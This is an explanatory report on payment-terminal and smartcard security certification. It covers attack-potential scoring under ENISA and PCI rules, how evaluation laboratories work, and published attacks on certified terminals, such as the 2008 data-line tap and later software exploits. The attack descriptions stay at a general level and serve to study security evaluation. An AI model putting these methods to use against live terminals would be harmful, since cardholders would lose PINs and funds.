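| **Special test samples** | Public or not needed | 0 | Not allowed |
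| | Restricted | 2 | Not allowed |
| | Sensitive | 5 | Not allowed |
| | Critical | 9 | Not allowed |

The lower bands start at 16 points for Basic, 21 for Enhanced-Basic and 25 for Moderate. A rating of "not practical" in any factor means the attack would be of no use to a real attacker, and it puts the product straight into High.

Expertise counts for more in the smartcard table, where an expert adds 5 points in identification, compared with 2 for a security box. The table also has higher levels for secret knowledge, up to Critical+, which covers information that only a few people at the chip maker can see.

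Samples count for less, because cards are cheap and easy to get. An attacker can destroy nine without adding any points to the attack's score. An attack is impractical if it needs more samples than a limit that depends on n, the number of products made. The limit for identification is the lower of 2,000 and n/(1 + (log n)²), and the limit for exploitation is the lower of 500 and n/(1 + (log n)³). For 20,000 cards, the limits are 1,025 and 248. For a bank card made by the million, the fixed limits of 2,000 and 500 apply.

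The scoring leaves out window of opportunity, since anyone who has a card can take it home, and adds a factor for special test samples. These samples may have some defences switched off or contain keys that the evaluator already knows. They speed up an evaluation, but a real attacker would struggle to get them, so the evaluator scores the attack with and without them and normally uses the lower result.

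Equipment earns the same points in both tables, but the smartcard document sorts it mainly by purchase price:

| Purchase price | Category |
|---|---|
| Up to €10,000 | Standard |
| €10,000 to €200,000 | Specialised |
| Over €200,000 | Bespoke |

The two ENISA documents don't always put similar machines in the same category. ENISA lists ion-beam systems as specialised for attacks on security boxes, but high-end ones as bespoke for attacks on smartcards. It lists three-dimensional X-ray equipment as bespoke for security boxes and specialised for smartcards.

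The same attack can get different ratings on the smartcard and security-box tables. Suppose an expert devises an attack in just under a month, using restricted information, two working samples and specialised tools. A proficient person can then repeat it on a live unit in under a day, using similar tools and needing no more than an hour's access where someone might notice. On the smartcard table, this attack scores 13 points for identification and 9 for exploitation, for a total of 22, which counts as Enhanced-Basic. On the security-box table, it scores 25, which counts as Moderate.

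### The Council's minimums for terminals

In version 6.1, the PCI Security Standards Council sets different minimums for different parts of a terminal. The first number below is the minimum total for identification and "initial exploitation", meaning one repetition of the attack. The second is how much of that total must come from exploitation.

| What the attacker wants to do | Minimum total | Minimum from exploitation |
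|---|---|---|
| Extract keys that protect PINs | 35 | 15 |
| Put a bug in a keypad used for PINs | 26 | 13 |
| Tamper with the chip-card reader | 20 | 10 |
| Alter prompts so that customers enter a PIN unencrypted | 18 | 9 |
| Read or change magnetic-stripe or contactless account data | 16 | 8 |

A requirement of 26/13 means that the Council requires a total of 26 points, of which at least 13 must come from exploitation. Grant Thornton's *PTS POI Security Requirement Change Analysis* (2025), written for the New Zealand payments body Payments NZ, describes it as "26 and 13 for identification and exploitation", which suggests 39 points altogether.

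The ranking roughly follows what a thief would gain, from every PIN typed into the terminal down to card numbers without PINs. Keys that protect only account data need 26/13, the same as a PIN keypad. If a merchant uses the keypad to enter card numbers but never PINs, the minimum drops to 16/8.

The Council sets a higher pass mark, 26/13 instead of 20/10, for the secure card reader–PIN (SCRP), which is used in systems where the customer enters a PIN on an ordinary phone or tablet. According to Grant Thornton, the Council introduced this class in version 5.

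For everything in the table except PIN keys, exploitation must supply half of the minimum total. For PIN keys it must supply only 15 of the 35 points, so the Council lets more of the protection come from the difficulty of devising the attack. A terminal can still fail on the exploitation minimum alone, as in a second imaginary attack, scored on the EU table. Devising this attack takes more than a month (5), experts in several fields (5), sensitive knowledge (3), two functional samples (3) and bespoke equipment (5), for 21 points. Repeating it takes up to a week (3), one expert (3), a fully operational terminal (4) and specialised tools (4), with no risk of detection, for 14 points. The attack scores the required 35 overall, but the terminal would fail because exploitation is one point short of 15.

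Some requirements have no minimum score at all, including A1, the rule on tamper detection and erasure.

These figures are for version 6.1 and may differ in version 7.0. Malone's announcement of version 7.0 mentions no change to any of the five minimums, but it describes only five of the 59 changed requirements. Grant Thornton found that physical requirements stayed largely the same from version 3 to version 6, so it is plausible, though unconfirmed, that version 7.0 kept the same minimums.

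### Scoring an attack on a keypad

Suppose a criminal group wants to put a bug behind a terminal's keypad to record PINs without triggering the tamper response. One member works out how to do it, and another then repeats it on a terminal from a shop. On the EU table, the attack might score as follows:

| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month | 3 | Up to a day | 2 |
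| Expertise | Expert | 2 | Proficient | 1 |
| Knowledge | Restricted | 2 | None beyond the script | 0 |
| Samples | Two functional | 3 | One fully operational | 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | Easy | 1 |
| **Total** | | **13** | | **12** |

The two functional samples count for 3 points because one sample is worth 2 points and the multiplier for two samples is 1.5. The "easy" window assumes that the second person does most of the work elsewhere and needs risky access to the terminal for less than an hour.

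The total is 25, below the Council's minimum of 26, and the exploitation score is 12, below its minimum of 13. If repeating the attack took up to a week instead of a day, exploitation would score 13 and the total would be 26, so the terminal would meet both minimums.

This calculation combines a PCI threshold with an EU table. The Council's own table may give different points for the same work, so the example shows how the arithmetic works but not whether a real terminal would be approved.

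In the EU table, "up to a day" means up to 8 hours of labour, so a ninth hour moves the attack into the next category. A manufacturer might win approval by adding a glued layer that takes an hour to remove, even though that layer would hardly discourage a thief who has already spent a month on the attack.

The result also depends on the assumptions about access. If the second person needed risky access for several hours, the window would be moderate instead of easy, and exploitation would score 14. If he could steal the terminal and work on it undisturbed, the window would add no points and exploitation would score 11. The same hardware would pass in the first case and fail in the second.

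ENISA notes that evaluators often estimate the effort of exploitation instead of carrying it out in full. A pass or fail could therefore depend on an evaluator's estimate of whether repeating the attack would take eight hours or nine. The manufacturer can dispute the estimate before the certifier decides, and has good reason to do so when the margin is one point.

### When every unit has the same key

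If every card of a model contains the same secret master key, an attacker who extracts it from one card has it for all of them. ENISA gives no exploitation points in such a case, because the script from the identification phase would already include the key and the next attacker could copy it instead of repeating the attack. ENISA's example is a master key in a chip's read-only memory, whose contents an attacker reads and unscrambles during identification.

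The design must then get all its points from identification, which is very hard on the smartcard table. An attack that takes more than a month (5) and needs experts in several fields (7), Critical+ knowledge (9), more than 100 samples (3) and several kinds of bespoke equipment (7) scores 31. These are the top ordinary ratings for every factor, and the total only just reaches High. Special test samples, difficult packaging or an exceptionally long attack can add points, but few designs could rely on them.

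ENISA states this rule for smartcards but not for security boxes, although the same reasoning should apply to both. If the Council's laboratories score shared keys this way, a terminal with a shared PIN key would get no exploitation points and so fail the 35/15 test, no matter how hard it was to extract the key the first time.

A shared key also gives an attacker more time. ENISA describes a card with its own keys, where the bank deactivates the keys within days of a report that the card is missing, so an attack that takes a week is impractical. If the card contains a key for the whole system, blocking that card does not help, and an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Where evaluators need a general cut-off for attack time, ENISA suggests three to five years, about as long as a generation of cards lasts.

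### What a score does not measure

A score can't be converted into a sum of money. On the smartcard table, an €11,000 machine and a €190,000 machine both count as specialised, so they earn the same points. ENISA warns that its price bands cover the cost of buying equipment, not the cost of an attack. A new ion-beam machine may cost hundreds of thousands of euros, but Anderson put the cost of renting one at about $100 an hour. ENISA lets evaluators reconsider the bespoke category when equipment can be rented, but the table has no column for rental costs.

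The score also doesn't measure how likely an attack is. It reflects the risk of arrest only through the window of opportunity, and it leaves out how many people might try the attack and how much they could steal. If two terminal models are equally hard to attack, they get the same score, even if one is used in five million shops and the other in five hundred. The more widely used model is a more attractive target because the cost of devising the attack can be spread over more victims.

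The points are not evenly spaced either. In the security-box table, going from 8 to 40 hours of identification work adds one point, and so does going from 40 to 180 hours. Each step means roughly five times as much work, so the scale is roughly logarithmic over this range. Anything over 180 hours earns 5 points, however long it takes. A total of 26 is therefore not 30% harder to reach than a total of 20, and nobody can calculate from the table how much harder it is.

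Two attacks with the same score may also suit different attackers. An attack that takes a proficient person more than a month with standard tools scores 7 points in identification for time, skill and equipment. So does one that takes a proficient person one day with a bespoke machine. The first suits a patient amateur, and the second someone with access to a well-equipped laboratory. A company that mainly fears one kind of attacker can't tell from the total which kind its product resists better.

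Scores also change as attack methods spread. When evaluators invent a new technique, the work of developing it counts towards the score only until a date that the certification body chooses, after which the technique counts as known. ENISA expects to revise its lists of equipment as tools get cheaper and easier to find, and the PCI Security Standards Council says it will periodically review its minimums.

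Reclassifying a piece of attack equipment can lower a terminal's rating without any change to the terminal's hardware. On the EU table, if a machine needed in both phases moves from bespoke to specialised, the attack loses 2 points in identification and 2 in exploitation. A terminal that scored exactly 35 for the security of its keys would then score 31 and drop from High to Moderate.

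## What do the evaluation laboratories do?

When evaluation laboratories attack a product, they have its design documents, working samples and often its source code, so they start with far more information than a thief. But they have much less time. European guidance suggests about three person-months of testing for a new card chip, and millions of people may then carry the chip for years.

### A terminal's path to approval

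A manufacturer picks a laboratory that the PCI Security Standards Council recognises and negotiates a price and a test date. The manufacturer can usually choose between the old and new versions of the requirements for twelve months after a new major version appears. The council's *Extension of Expiration of the PCI PTS POI v6 Security Requirements* (2025) kept this overlap for the change from version 6 to version 7.

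The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI PIN Transaction Security Device Testing and Approval Program Guide* (2020) requires the manufacturer to give the laboratory three working terminals and the accessories needed to make simulated PIN payments. The manufacturer must also supply circuit diagrams, records of design changes, and instructions for special modes such as loading and erasing keys. On a form, the manufacturer states for each requirement that the terminal meets it or that it does not apply. The laboratory checks these answers, and the Council refuses any report with a "no" answer.

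Testing can generally start within two weeks of the laboratory receiving everything it needs. Staff must do the testing at the laboratory, except when they review source code or inspect the manufacturer's procedures. A test cycle covers every applicable test on one version of the terminal. If the laboratory finds a fault that requires a change to the firmware or the physical design, the manufacturer must resubmit the terminal and pay for a new cycle.

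Besides trying to break in, the laboratory looks for keys that leak through side channels, such as power consumption or radio emissions. It must keep the recorded waveforms for at least six months after approval in case the Council asks for them. It also fuzzes the device by sending it large amounts of malformed or unexpected input to see whether it behaves incorrectly. The laboratory must include sample fuzzing results in its report and explain why it chose those tests.

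Once the manufacturer has signed a release, the laboratory sends its report directly to the Council, which has 14 days to raise questions. The Council has another seven days after each satisfactory answer, until nothing is left to resolve. Questions raised after the first 14 days must normally stay within the areas it has already queried, so a reviewer who misses a problem in that period may be unable to raise it later. The Council can also reject a poor report without reading all of it.

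The Council bases its decision solely on the laboratory's report and grants no partial approvals. It lists each approved terminal on its website with the exact model and its hardware and firmware versions, although the manufacturer can delay the listing for up to six months. Two more working terminals go into an archive, which in 2020 was at a Mastercard office in Knutsford, England. The Council can use them to test new attack techniques, or to investigate when criminals compromise that model in the field.

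### When an approved terminal changes

Approval covers only terminals identical to those the laboratory tested, so the manufacturer has to report any change that might affect security. The laboratory decides how much evaluation the change needs. For a minor change, it writes to the PCI Security Standards Council explaining why the terminal still complies. For anything more serious, it does a delta evaluation, which retests the terminal against the requirements that the change affects. The Council strongly recommends that manufacturers return to the original laboratory for minor changes.

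A terminal needs a full evaluation, not a delta evaluation, to move from one major version of the requirements to the next. Since version 6, a laboratory must also re-examine a terminal's firmware every three years, even if nothing has changed. The laboratory looks at seven areas, including remote access, the separation between applications and how the manufacturer handles newly discovered vulnerabilities.

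In its FAQs, the PCI Security Standards Council allows a laboratory to reuse earlier results for a terminal's network software if the manufacturer can show that the software is identical to what was evaluated before. If whoever deploys the terminal adds a network service that the manufacturer's security guidance does not cover, the approval is invalid for that installation until a delta evaluation succeeds, even if the hardware is unchanged.

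One design can also appear on the public list several times. A company that sells another manufacturer's approved terminal under its own name, changing only the nameplate, gets a new approval number without new testing, and its listing need not mention the original manufacturer. The number of approvals is therefore higher than the number of designs that laboratories have independently tested.

### From chip to finished card

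A chip maker that wants an EMVCo certificate first registers as a vendor and signs a security evaluation agreement. According to EMVCo's *Chip & Platform Approval Process*, the chip maker then fills in a questionnaire about the product, pays EMVCo's invoice and asks its laboratory to send in the evaluation report. EMVCo checks that the report is complete, including a vulnerability analysis and the results of penetration testing, in which the laboratory attacks the chip. If the report doesn't meet the requirements, EMVCo works with the laboratory until it does. EMVCo then issues a numbered certificate, but publishes it only if the chip maker asks.

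A finished card combines a chip, an operating system and a payment application, often from different companies. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Guidance for smartcard evaluation* (2024), which European certifiers use for Common Criteria evaluations, recommends that the laboratory evaluate the chip first, then the operating system on that chip, then the application on both. At each later step, the laboratory reuses the earlier results and concentrates on the new layer. Testing the software without the chip could show that the code is correct, but not that the finished product resists attack.

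EMVCo's process has a similar structure. According to EMVCo's *Card & Mobile*, the chip for one type of card application must be certified before card approval can start. The card maker later submits functional test reports and a separate security evaluation of the card. Keysight, which runs one of the recognised laboratories, calls its card evaluations composite because they reuse the results for the chip and sometimes the platform.

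Composite evaluation saves a great deal of work because one chip can go into many card products, but problems can arise where the layers meet. A chip maker's certificate comes with instructions for programmers, such as which calculations to repeat as a check. ENISA warns that programmers may not follow these instructions, or may use the chip in a way that nobody tested. The laboratory evaluating the composite product has to look for such cases. It can consult the laboratory that tested the chip, but only with the chip vendor's consent.

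Laboratories face the same difficulty with terminals. A ticket machine may contain a keypad and a card reader that other laboratories have already approved. If the laboratory testing the whole machine cannot get their reports, for instance because the components come from different vendors, it must work out what else it needs to test. The PCI Security Standards Council requires the laboratory to turn the job down if it can't do that extra work.

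### How a laboratory chooses its attacks

Chip evaluators start with a list of every attack they know that might work on this kind of product, then adapt it as they study the design. The Joint Interpretation Library describes three kinds of change. Evaluators remove an attack if the source code shows an adequate defence, but keep it if they have any doubt. They add attacks that the code suggests, for example when a single yes-or-no test guards an important secret and they know how to flip the result of such a test. They also tune general methods to the particular chip.

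Unlike a black-box tester, who sees only what an outsider would see, a laboratory with the source code can go straight to the weakest point, which a thief might need months to find.

The list draws on a catalogue maintained by chip makers, card makers, laboratories and certifiers. ENISA publishes only an outline of the attack categories, which include physical changes to the chip, disabled sensors, deliberately caused errors, side channels, leftover test functions and weak random numbers. Laboratories have to ask the certifiers for detailed descriptions and example scores. They must consider every attack in the outline but need not try each one, and the certifier must approve their selection. ENISA also encourages them to look for new attacks, because the catalogue covers only what its contributors already know.

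A certified chip may still have weaknesses that its laboratory knows about. The chip fails if an attack succeeds with a score within the range the chip is supposed to resist. If a successful attack scores above that range, the laboratory records a "residual vulnerability" and the chip can pass. With the certifier's agreement, the laboratory can also drop a planned attack that would score above the range, but it must still record the weakness.

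### Open samples

Some attacks would take too long to test on an ordinary chip, so the manufacturer may lend the laboratory a special test sample, which the smartcard table allows for. On one kind, called an open sample, evaluators can run their own test programs and sometimes switch off protections in the firmware. The manufacturer does not alter the silicon, because the results might then not apply to the real product. When testing software on a certified chip, evaluators can leave out the software's defences but cannot disable the chip's own.

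For example, an evaluator may want to know whether a flash of light at the right place and moment makes a chip reveal part of a key. On a finished card, she would have to try a huge number of positions, timings and strengths, and the card might disable itself when it detected an attempt. She can instead find the weak spots quickly on an open sample, without losing the chip, and then test only those on the finished card.

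A sample with known secrets keeps its defences, but the evaluator knows or chooses the key. After recovering part of the key, she can check that part and estimate how long the rest would take instead of recovering it all. She can also use the sample to learn how the chip's power consumption relates to its key, then use that knowledge in an attack. A real attacker might learn this from a "sibling product", a similar chip already on the market with fewer defences, so the manufacturer has to investigate whether one exists.

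The laboratory must justify each request for open samples with a specific attack, and ENISA tells certifiers and manufacturers to decline routine requests. These restrictions and the double scoring of attacks that use open samples limit the risk that a chip fails evaluation because of an attack that is possible only with the manufacturer's help. But the restrictions also give the manufacturer a say in which tools the laboratory gets.

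### How much testing buys a certificate

ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, assuming that the laboratory has already analysed its vulnerabilities. For a composite product built on a certified chip, it suggests one to three person-months, depending on the product's complexity. Laboratories can depart from these figures if they explain why to the certifier. The figures are for the most demanding level of vulnerability analysis under the Common Criteria, not for EMVCo's scheme or for terminals. They are still a reasonable guide to the effort of testing a card chip, because EMVCo also requires resistance to attacks in the High band.

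The whole process takes longer than the attacks. According to the Joint Interpretation Library, six months is achievable for a product on a chip that already has a certificate, if the developers know the Common Criteria and the evaluators know the type of application. The accompanying plan also assumes unlimited evaluators, documents that always arrive on time and no serious problems, so many real evaluations probably take longer. The Council's guide gives no typical length for terminal evaluations and states only that it depends on the scope of the work and how well the manufacturer has prepared.

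Prices are even harder to establish because manufacturers negotiate fees privately with laboratories, so outsiders cannot calculate the total cost of a certificate. In addition to the laboratory's fee, the PCI Security Standards Council charges for each new evaluation report and bills an annual fee for each listing, while EMVCo charges for new products, renewals and extensions.

Three person-months is a short time to test a design used in so many cards. At 180 hours a month, it comes to 540 hours, or about an eighth of a second for each of the roughly 16 million cards that depend on an average evaluated product. Identical cards don't need separate testing, but an attacker who expects to profit from thousands of them can justify spending much more than 540 hours attacking their shared design.

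Laboratories extrapolate when an attack would take longer than the evaluation. ENISA considers it unlikely that an evaluator will spend more than three months attacking a product, but the score has to reflect how long the complete attack would take. The evaluator may therefore recover part of a key and calculate the time needed for the rest. To claim that an attack would take more than four months, she needs measurements that support the estimate, and a lucky result does not count. Extrapolation works well for slow but predictable attacks, but it cannot account for an attack that nobody thought of during the evaluation.

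A manufacturer that disputes the score might argue, for example, that a step needs an expert rather than a proficient person. If the dispute is about an extrapolation, the laboratory has to do extra tests, which must not replace other planned attacks. If the two sides still disagree, the certifier decides. For terminals, the Council's published procedure describes discussions between the manufacturer and the laboratory when tests reveal problems, but it describes no comparable hearing over the score.

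### Factories and shipping

Laboratory tests do not detect whether someone has modified a terminal on its way to the shop or leaked a chip's secret design files. A leak also undermines the points a product earned for secrecy, so ENISA requires a site audit before evaluators can treat information as well protected.

EMVCo may also require audits of the sites where companies develop and produce its products, and it issues letters for sites that have been audited. EMVCo's *Development / Production Site Attestation Letter* (2024) covers Iccore Technologies' development site in Istanbul. A *Development / Production Site Attestation Letter* (2023) covers Giesecke+Devrient's card factory in Twinsburg, Ohio. Both name Applus+ as the laboratory and refer to audit guidelines from May 2015. Those guidelines were nine years old when EMVCo issued the 2024 letter, although EMVCo had updated its main evaluation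 process two months earlier.

For terminals, the PCI Security Standards Council's documents contradict each other on whether laboratories validate the life-cycle module, which covers manufacturing and the journey to the place where someone loads the first payment keys. In version 6.1 of its requirements, the Council describes the information in this module as "not currently validated", though manufacturers still have to supply it. But in its 2020 guide, the Council tells laboratories to validate the life-cycle requirements by reviewing documents and looking for evidence that manufacturers follow their own procedures. Grant Thornton also reports that manufacturing and supply-chain security came within the scope of laboratory testing with version 5.

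The sentence in version 6.1 may be left over from before version 5, in which case laboratories do check life-cycle security, though largely through documents. The guide allows laboratory staff to visit the manufacturer for this check but does not require it. It is unclear whether version 7.0 resolves the contradiction. Buyers can also ask a manufacturer to attest that the hardware and firmware versions they are buying match the Council's list, but this confirms only the version numbers, which would still match if someone altered the terminal in transit.

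### Can a manufacturer buy a pass?

The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, so a laboratory known for strictness might lose customers to a more lenient one. Price competition also gives laboratories a reason to do as little work as the rules allow. In *Smart Cards*, the consultancy jtsec offers to help manufacturers get "better fees through their partner labs".

Laboratories also sell help before the evaluation. Applus+ Laboratories' *Evaluate IC, Platform and application security to obtain EMVCo Certification* advertises testing during the earliest stages of product development. The PCI Security Standards Council lets laboratories review a manufacturer's design and explain how to bring it into compliance, but forbids them to advise on the design itself. That line must be hard to draw in practice. Early testing can improve a product, because design changes cost less before production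 starts. But a laboratory that has told a manufacturer its design looks sound may find it awkward to fail that design later.

The laboratory needs the manufacturer's consent to release a report, so a terminal could apparently fail at one laboratory and pass at another without the Council knowing about the failure. For some finished cards, EMVCo lets the manufacturer see the test reports before deciding whether to submit the product. Failed attempts are harder to hide under Common Criteria because, according to the Joint Interpretation Library, certifiers approve the scope of an evaluation before it starts and monitor the work throughout.

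Defenders of the system can point out that laboratories need recognition to do this work. A laboratory that lost EMVCo's recognition would lose all of its EMVCo security customers, so passing a weak product to please one manufacturer is a considerable risk. A laboratory also doesn't lose money in the short run by finding a fault in a terminal, because the manufacturer has to pay for another test cycle.

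The threat works only if the approving body can recognise bad work. EMVCo oversees only 14 security laboratories, so its reviewers can compare many reports from each and may notice if one regularly gives higher scores for similar attacks. But a reviewer who has only the report can spot a missing test more easily than one done carelessly. The Council has access to waveforms and archived terminals, so it could check a report by repeating a measurement or an attack. How often it does so is not public, and in 2008 Drimer and colleagues found quite basic flaws in approved terminals.

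Outsiders can't easily judge this work because its details are confidential. The public can see that a terminal is approved and read its security policy, which explains how to use it safely, but can't see which attacks the laboratory tried, how long it spent or by how many points the terminal passed. A bank choosing between two approved terminals therefore can't tell whether one barely passed.

Keeping the attacks secret makes sense because a thief could use a full report to repeat them on units already in use. There is less reason to hide how many hours a laboratory spent or how many products each laboratory fails. Publishing those figures would help a thief very little, and it would let banks and researchers check whether some laboratories are easier to pass than others.

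## How have certified terminals been broken?

In most published attacks on certified terminals, the attackers got card details and PINs from a part that the designers had protected less well, such as the wire to the card or the software that runs the purchase, without reaching the keys that the battery, mesh and switches protect. Criminals have also tampered with terminals in shops, or before shops received them.

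### A paperclip against a $25,000 requirement

The best-documented case is the 2008 study of the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme by Drimer and colleagues, who bought two of each model, one to take apart and one to attack. Both models had passed Visa's own evaluation for PIN entry devices, which required a terminal to meet at least one of four conditions:

- defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal
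- the terminal would detect someone inserting a bug to steal PINs
- inserting the bug would take more than ten hours
- inserting the bug would cost more than $25,000.

The researchers concluded that neither terminal met any of them.

The weak point was the exposed data line between the card and the terminal. The line carried the card's details and also the PIN, because British cards checked the PIN themselves. Neither was encrypted, so a thief who tapped the line could read both.

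The Ingenico terminal had a compartment at the back for optional expansion cards. The compartment was not meant to be tamper-proof, and the circuit board's mesh stopped anyone from drilling through to more sensitive wiring. But the designers had left holes in the board for sockets that were missing from every unit the researchers examined. Through these holes, the researchers could reach the data line with a bent paperclip. They didn't need to drill, and the attack neither set off an alarm nor left a mark on the outside. The Dione terminal had no such compartment, but it couldn't detect drilling from the rear, so the researchers could reach the data line with a needle through a small hole.

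With some practice, attaching the tap took minutes. In *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, their questions and answers about the study, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson estimated that the equipment for recording and analysing purchases cost a couple of hundred pounds, and said the attacker would also need some experience of digital design. Visa's minimum of $25,000 was about £12,600 at the exchange rate in ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked*, so the equipment cost roughly 2% of that minimum.

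A small recorder would fit inside the Ingenico terminal's compartment, hidden even from a customer holding the terminal. Each purchase takes up about a kilobyte, so a cheap memory chip could hold thousands. The Dione terminal would need a wire to a recorder under the counter. The terminal would have trouble detecting either tap, because a good probe barely changes the signal. Drimer and colleagues note that in earlier work, terminals kept working with a 1.5-metre cable between the card slot and the card.

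The researchers also tried the attack in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight*. With the owner's consent, they tapped a terminal and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN during a purchase, without triggering the terminal's tamper detection.

Repeating the Ingenico attack might score 8 points for exploitation on ENISA's table for security boxes: 0 for a few minutes' work, 1 for a proficient person, 4 for a terminal in live use, 2 for standard equipment and 1 for brief access in a shop. The PCI Security Standards Council now requires that tampering with a chip-card reader score at least 10 points for exploitation. Even allowing for differences between the two tables, the terminal would probably fail certification today.

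### Why the PIN was readable

EMV lets a terminal encrypt the PIN before sending it to the card, but only if the card can do the public-key calculations needed to decrypt it. British banks had issued cheaper cards that couldn't do these calculations. Drimer and colleagues estimate that this saved perhaps $1 per card across 70 million accounts.

The card details would have been readable even with better cards. They included an exact copy of the magnetic-strip data, which the chip sent to terminals for compatibility with older systems. A thief with this copy and the PIN could make a magnetic-strip card and use it to withdraw cash abroad, or from some British cash machines that still accepted such cards.

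In 2002, Visa proposed that banks store a different check code in the chip's copy of the magnetic-strip data, so that a strip made from that copy would fail wherever the issuing bank checked the code. APACS, the British banks' trade association, said this was mandatory from January 2008. The researchers tested cards issued that February and still found exact copies of the strip data on the chips.

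Decisions by several organisations made tapping the line valuable. Terminal makers left it exposed, and banks bought cards that couldn't receive an encrypted PIN and kept accepting magnetic strips. Better cards would have hidden the PIN from someone who only listened, but not always from someone who could also alter the signals. On 8 of the 15 cards the researchers examined, the list of PIN-checking methods had no signature, so an attacker could change it and trick the terminal into sending the PIN unencrypted.

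### Mesh, design or evaluation?

Drimer and colleagues found that the individual protections mostly worked as intended. The terminals were vulnerable because their designers had focused on protecting the banks' keys and left the customers' data outside the mesh.

An industry insider who had helped design a closely related product told the researchers that each module met or exceeded the industry's best practice, but nobody had told its designers how it fitted into the security of the whole system. The core EMV specifications ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 pages on testing and 810 from Visa, and none of them gave a short account of what each component had to protect. The researchers recommended a public document of a few pages that did. With it, an engineer laying out the Ingenico circuit board might have known that the card's data line needed protection and reconsidered the holes in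 the board.

The scope of the evaluations is harder to blame, because Visa's conditions explicitly covered bugs that steal PINs, and the APACS requirements covered tapping devices in both the terminal and its card reader. The laboratories passed terminals that failed the requirements as written. A survey done mostly in 2005, with the cooperation of Ingenico engineers, had already described flaws of this kind.

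The requirement may have been impossible to meet. The researchers proposed another attack, in which a thief slides a thin, flexible circuit into the card slot, between the card and the reader's contacts, and the circuit transmits what it picks up. They had not built it, but they could think of no good way to defend a small, cheap terminal against it. This explains why a laboratory might have given up on the card slot, but not why it accepted a terminal that a paperclip could defeat. A laboratory that thought the requirement impossible could have failed every terminal, but the manufacturers, who paid for the tests, would not have welcomed that.

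### What the certificates meant

The Dione terminal had only Visa's approval. The Ingenico terminal also had approval from APACS, which described it as "Common Criteria Evaluated". It had not been certified under the Common Criteria, a process which a government body oversees, although the label suggests it had.

GCHQ, the intelligence agency responsible for Common Criteria certification in the UK, told the researchers that the Ingenico terminal had never been certified under the scheme. APACS had approved it based on a secret report from a laboratory it refused to name. GCHQ did not object to the word "evaluated" and would act only if someone falsely claimed that a product was "certified", though few shopkeepers could have known the difference. *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2009) reports that the official list of certified products contained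 no PIN entry devices as of November 2009.

The researchers had sent a draft to Visa, APACS, GCHQ and both makers in November 2007. They asked to see the evaluation reports and asked whether the terminals would lose their approval and the laboratories their licences. They got substantive answers only in February 2008, as the BBC broadcast approached.

| Who | Reply |
|---|---|
| Visa | None, although someone there downloaded the draft |
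| APACS | The evaluations were not defective, the attack was harder than described and criminals had simpler methods, so the terminals would stay in use |
| GCHQ | The Ingenico terminal was outside its oversight, and reports on certified products must be public |
| Verifone, which had acquired Dione's owner | Referred the questions to APACS, Visa and GCHQ |
| Ingenico | No answer to the researchers, but an unattributed statement to the press |

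In that statement, which ITPro quotes, Ingenico argued that the method needed specialist knowledge, could not be repeated on a large scale and did not account for the industry's fraud monitoring. Someone does have to fit each tap by hand, but one tap can record thousands of cards, so a gang doesn't need many terminals.

APACS said that very few British terminals had been compromised and that banks had detected the resulting frauds quickly. The 2009 article contrasts this with a then-recent case in which a defendant was convicted of £2 million of fraud from terminal tampering, with the potential for a further £16 million. APACS also told ITPro that the attack was technically feasible but not news, and that criminals generally captured PINs with pinhole cameras. That may well have been true, but it is a weak defence of a terminal that had been approved as resistant to bugs.

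### Attacks through software

Most later attacks by independent researchers have targeted software. Many terminals run the payment program on an application processor, separate from the secure processor or security module that holds the keys. An attacker who controls the application processor may not be able to read the keys, but can often use the terminal to collect PINs.

In July 2012 the German firm Security Research Labs found this weakness in the most widely used terminal in Germany, the Artema Hybrid, then a Verifone product. SRLabs' *Payment terminals allow for remote PIN capture and card cloning* (2012) describes memory errors that let an attacker take control of the terminal over a network or, in some software versions, through a serial port. An attacker could also reach a debugging port without opening the case. The security module let the application processor control the screen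 and the PIN pad, so an attacker could ask for a PIN and record it. According to Computerwoche's *Artema Hybrid point-of-sale devices can be hacked remotely, researchers say* (2012), the team planned to make a counterfeit card from captured data and withdraw money with it.

iTnews' *PIN-stealing vulnerability found in popular PoS terminal* reported that the security module was unaffected. SRLabs itself said only that it had not yet investigated whether anyone could extract the keys. It expected software patches to fix the memory errors, often remotely. The debugging port was a harder problem because the processor had no setting to switch it off, so terminals already in shops would probably stay vulnerable to anyone who could touch them.

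That same month, researchers from the British firm MWR showed that an attacker could compromise a terminal by inserting a specially programmed card. WithSecure's *PinPadPwn* (2012), the slides from their talk, covers flaws in three terminals without naming the vendors, who were still working on the flaws. In one demonstration, a terminal loaded the researchers' code from the card and ran a simple game, according to eWeek's *Black Hat Credit Card Payment Terminals at Risk*. The researchers said they had found vulnerabilities in terminals from all the vendors. Owano (2012), in *Chip and pin terminals shown to harvest customer info*, reported that thousands of card readers would need reprogramming. The attack would not require a dishonest employee or a fake uniform, because shops expect customers to put cards into the terminal.

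In December 2015 SRLabs reported a class break. Many terminals used the same secret key to check signed messages, and some stored it in a security module that leaked valid signatures through small timing differences. An attacker could get a signature from a weak module and use it against better-protected models. A model's stronger protection therefore made little difference if a weaker module shared its key.

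### Verifone and Ingenico in 2020

The most detailed later study, *POSWorld* (Stennikov and Yunusov, 2020), covers Ingenico's Telium 2 series and Verifone's VX and MX series. It quotes company figures of 20 million Telium 2 terminals and more than 7 million terminals running the VX operating system.

The Ingenico terminal's tamper response worked as it should when someone opened the case, but the flash memory that held its software was undamaged, and the researchers could read it with special equipment. Attackers could do the same to a terminal they own, look for mistakes in the software, and then attack a second terminal without opening it. They would lose the first terminal's keys, but they don't need them for this attack. Erasing the keys makes it harder to steal them from a particular terminal, but it doesn't stop an attacker from studying the design.

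The researchers found fixed passwords, undocumented service functions and several memory errors. An attacker could combine these to take full control of a terminal. Most of the Ingenico flaws required physical access, but some could be exploited remotely, according to Positive Technologies' *vulnerabilities in Ingenico POS terminals allowed hackers to intercept PIN code*. The Verifone attacks required physical access. They could let an attacker intercept PINs and show the customer one amount while charging another, according to Positive Technologies' *Fix issued for Verifone POS terminals*.

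The Ingenico terminals had a separate chip for encryption, but Stennikov and Yunusov report that the Verifone models did not. In the Ingenico terminal they studied, an attacker who controlled the main payment program could still read the PIN, because it went to that program unencrypted before reaching the chip. Encrypting online PINs immediately is supposed to prevent this.

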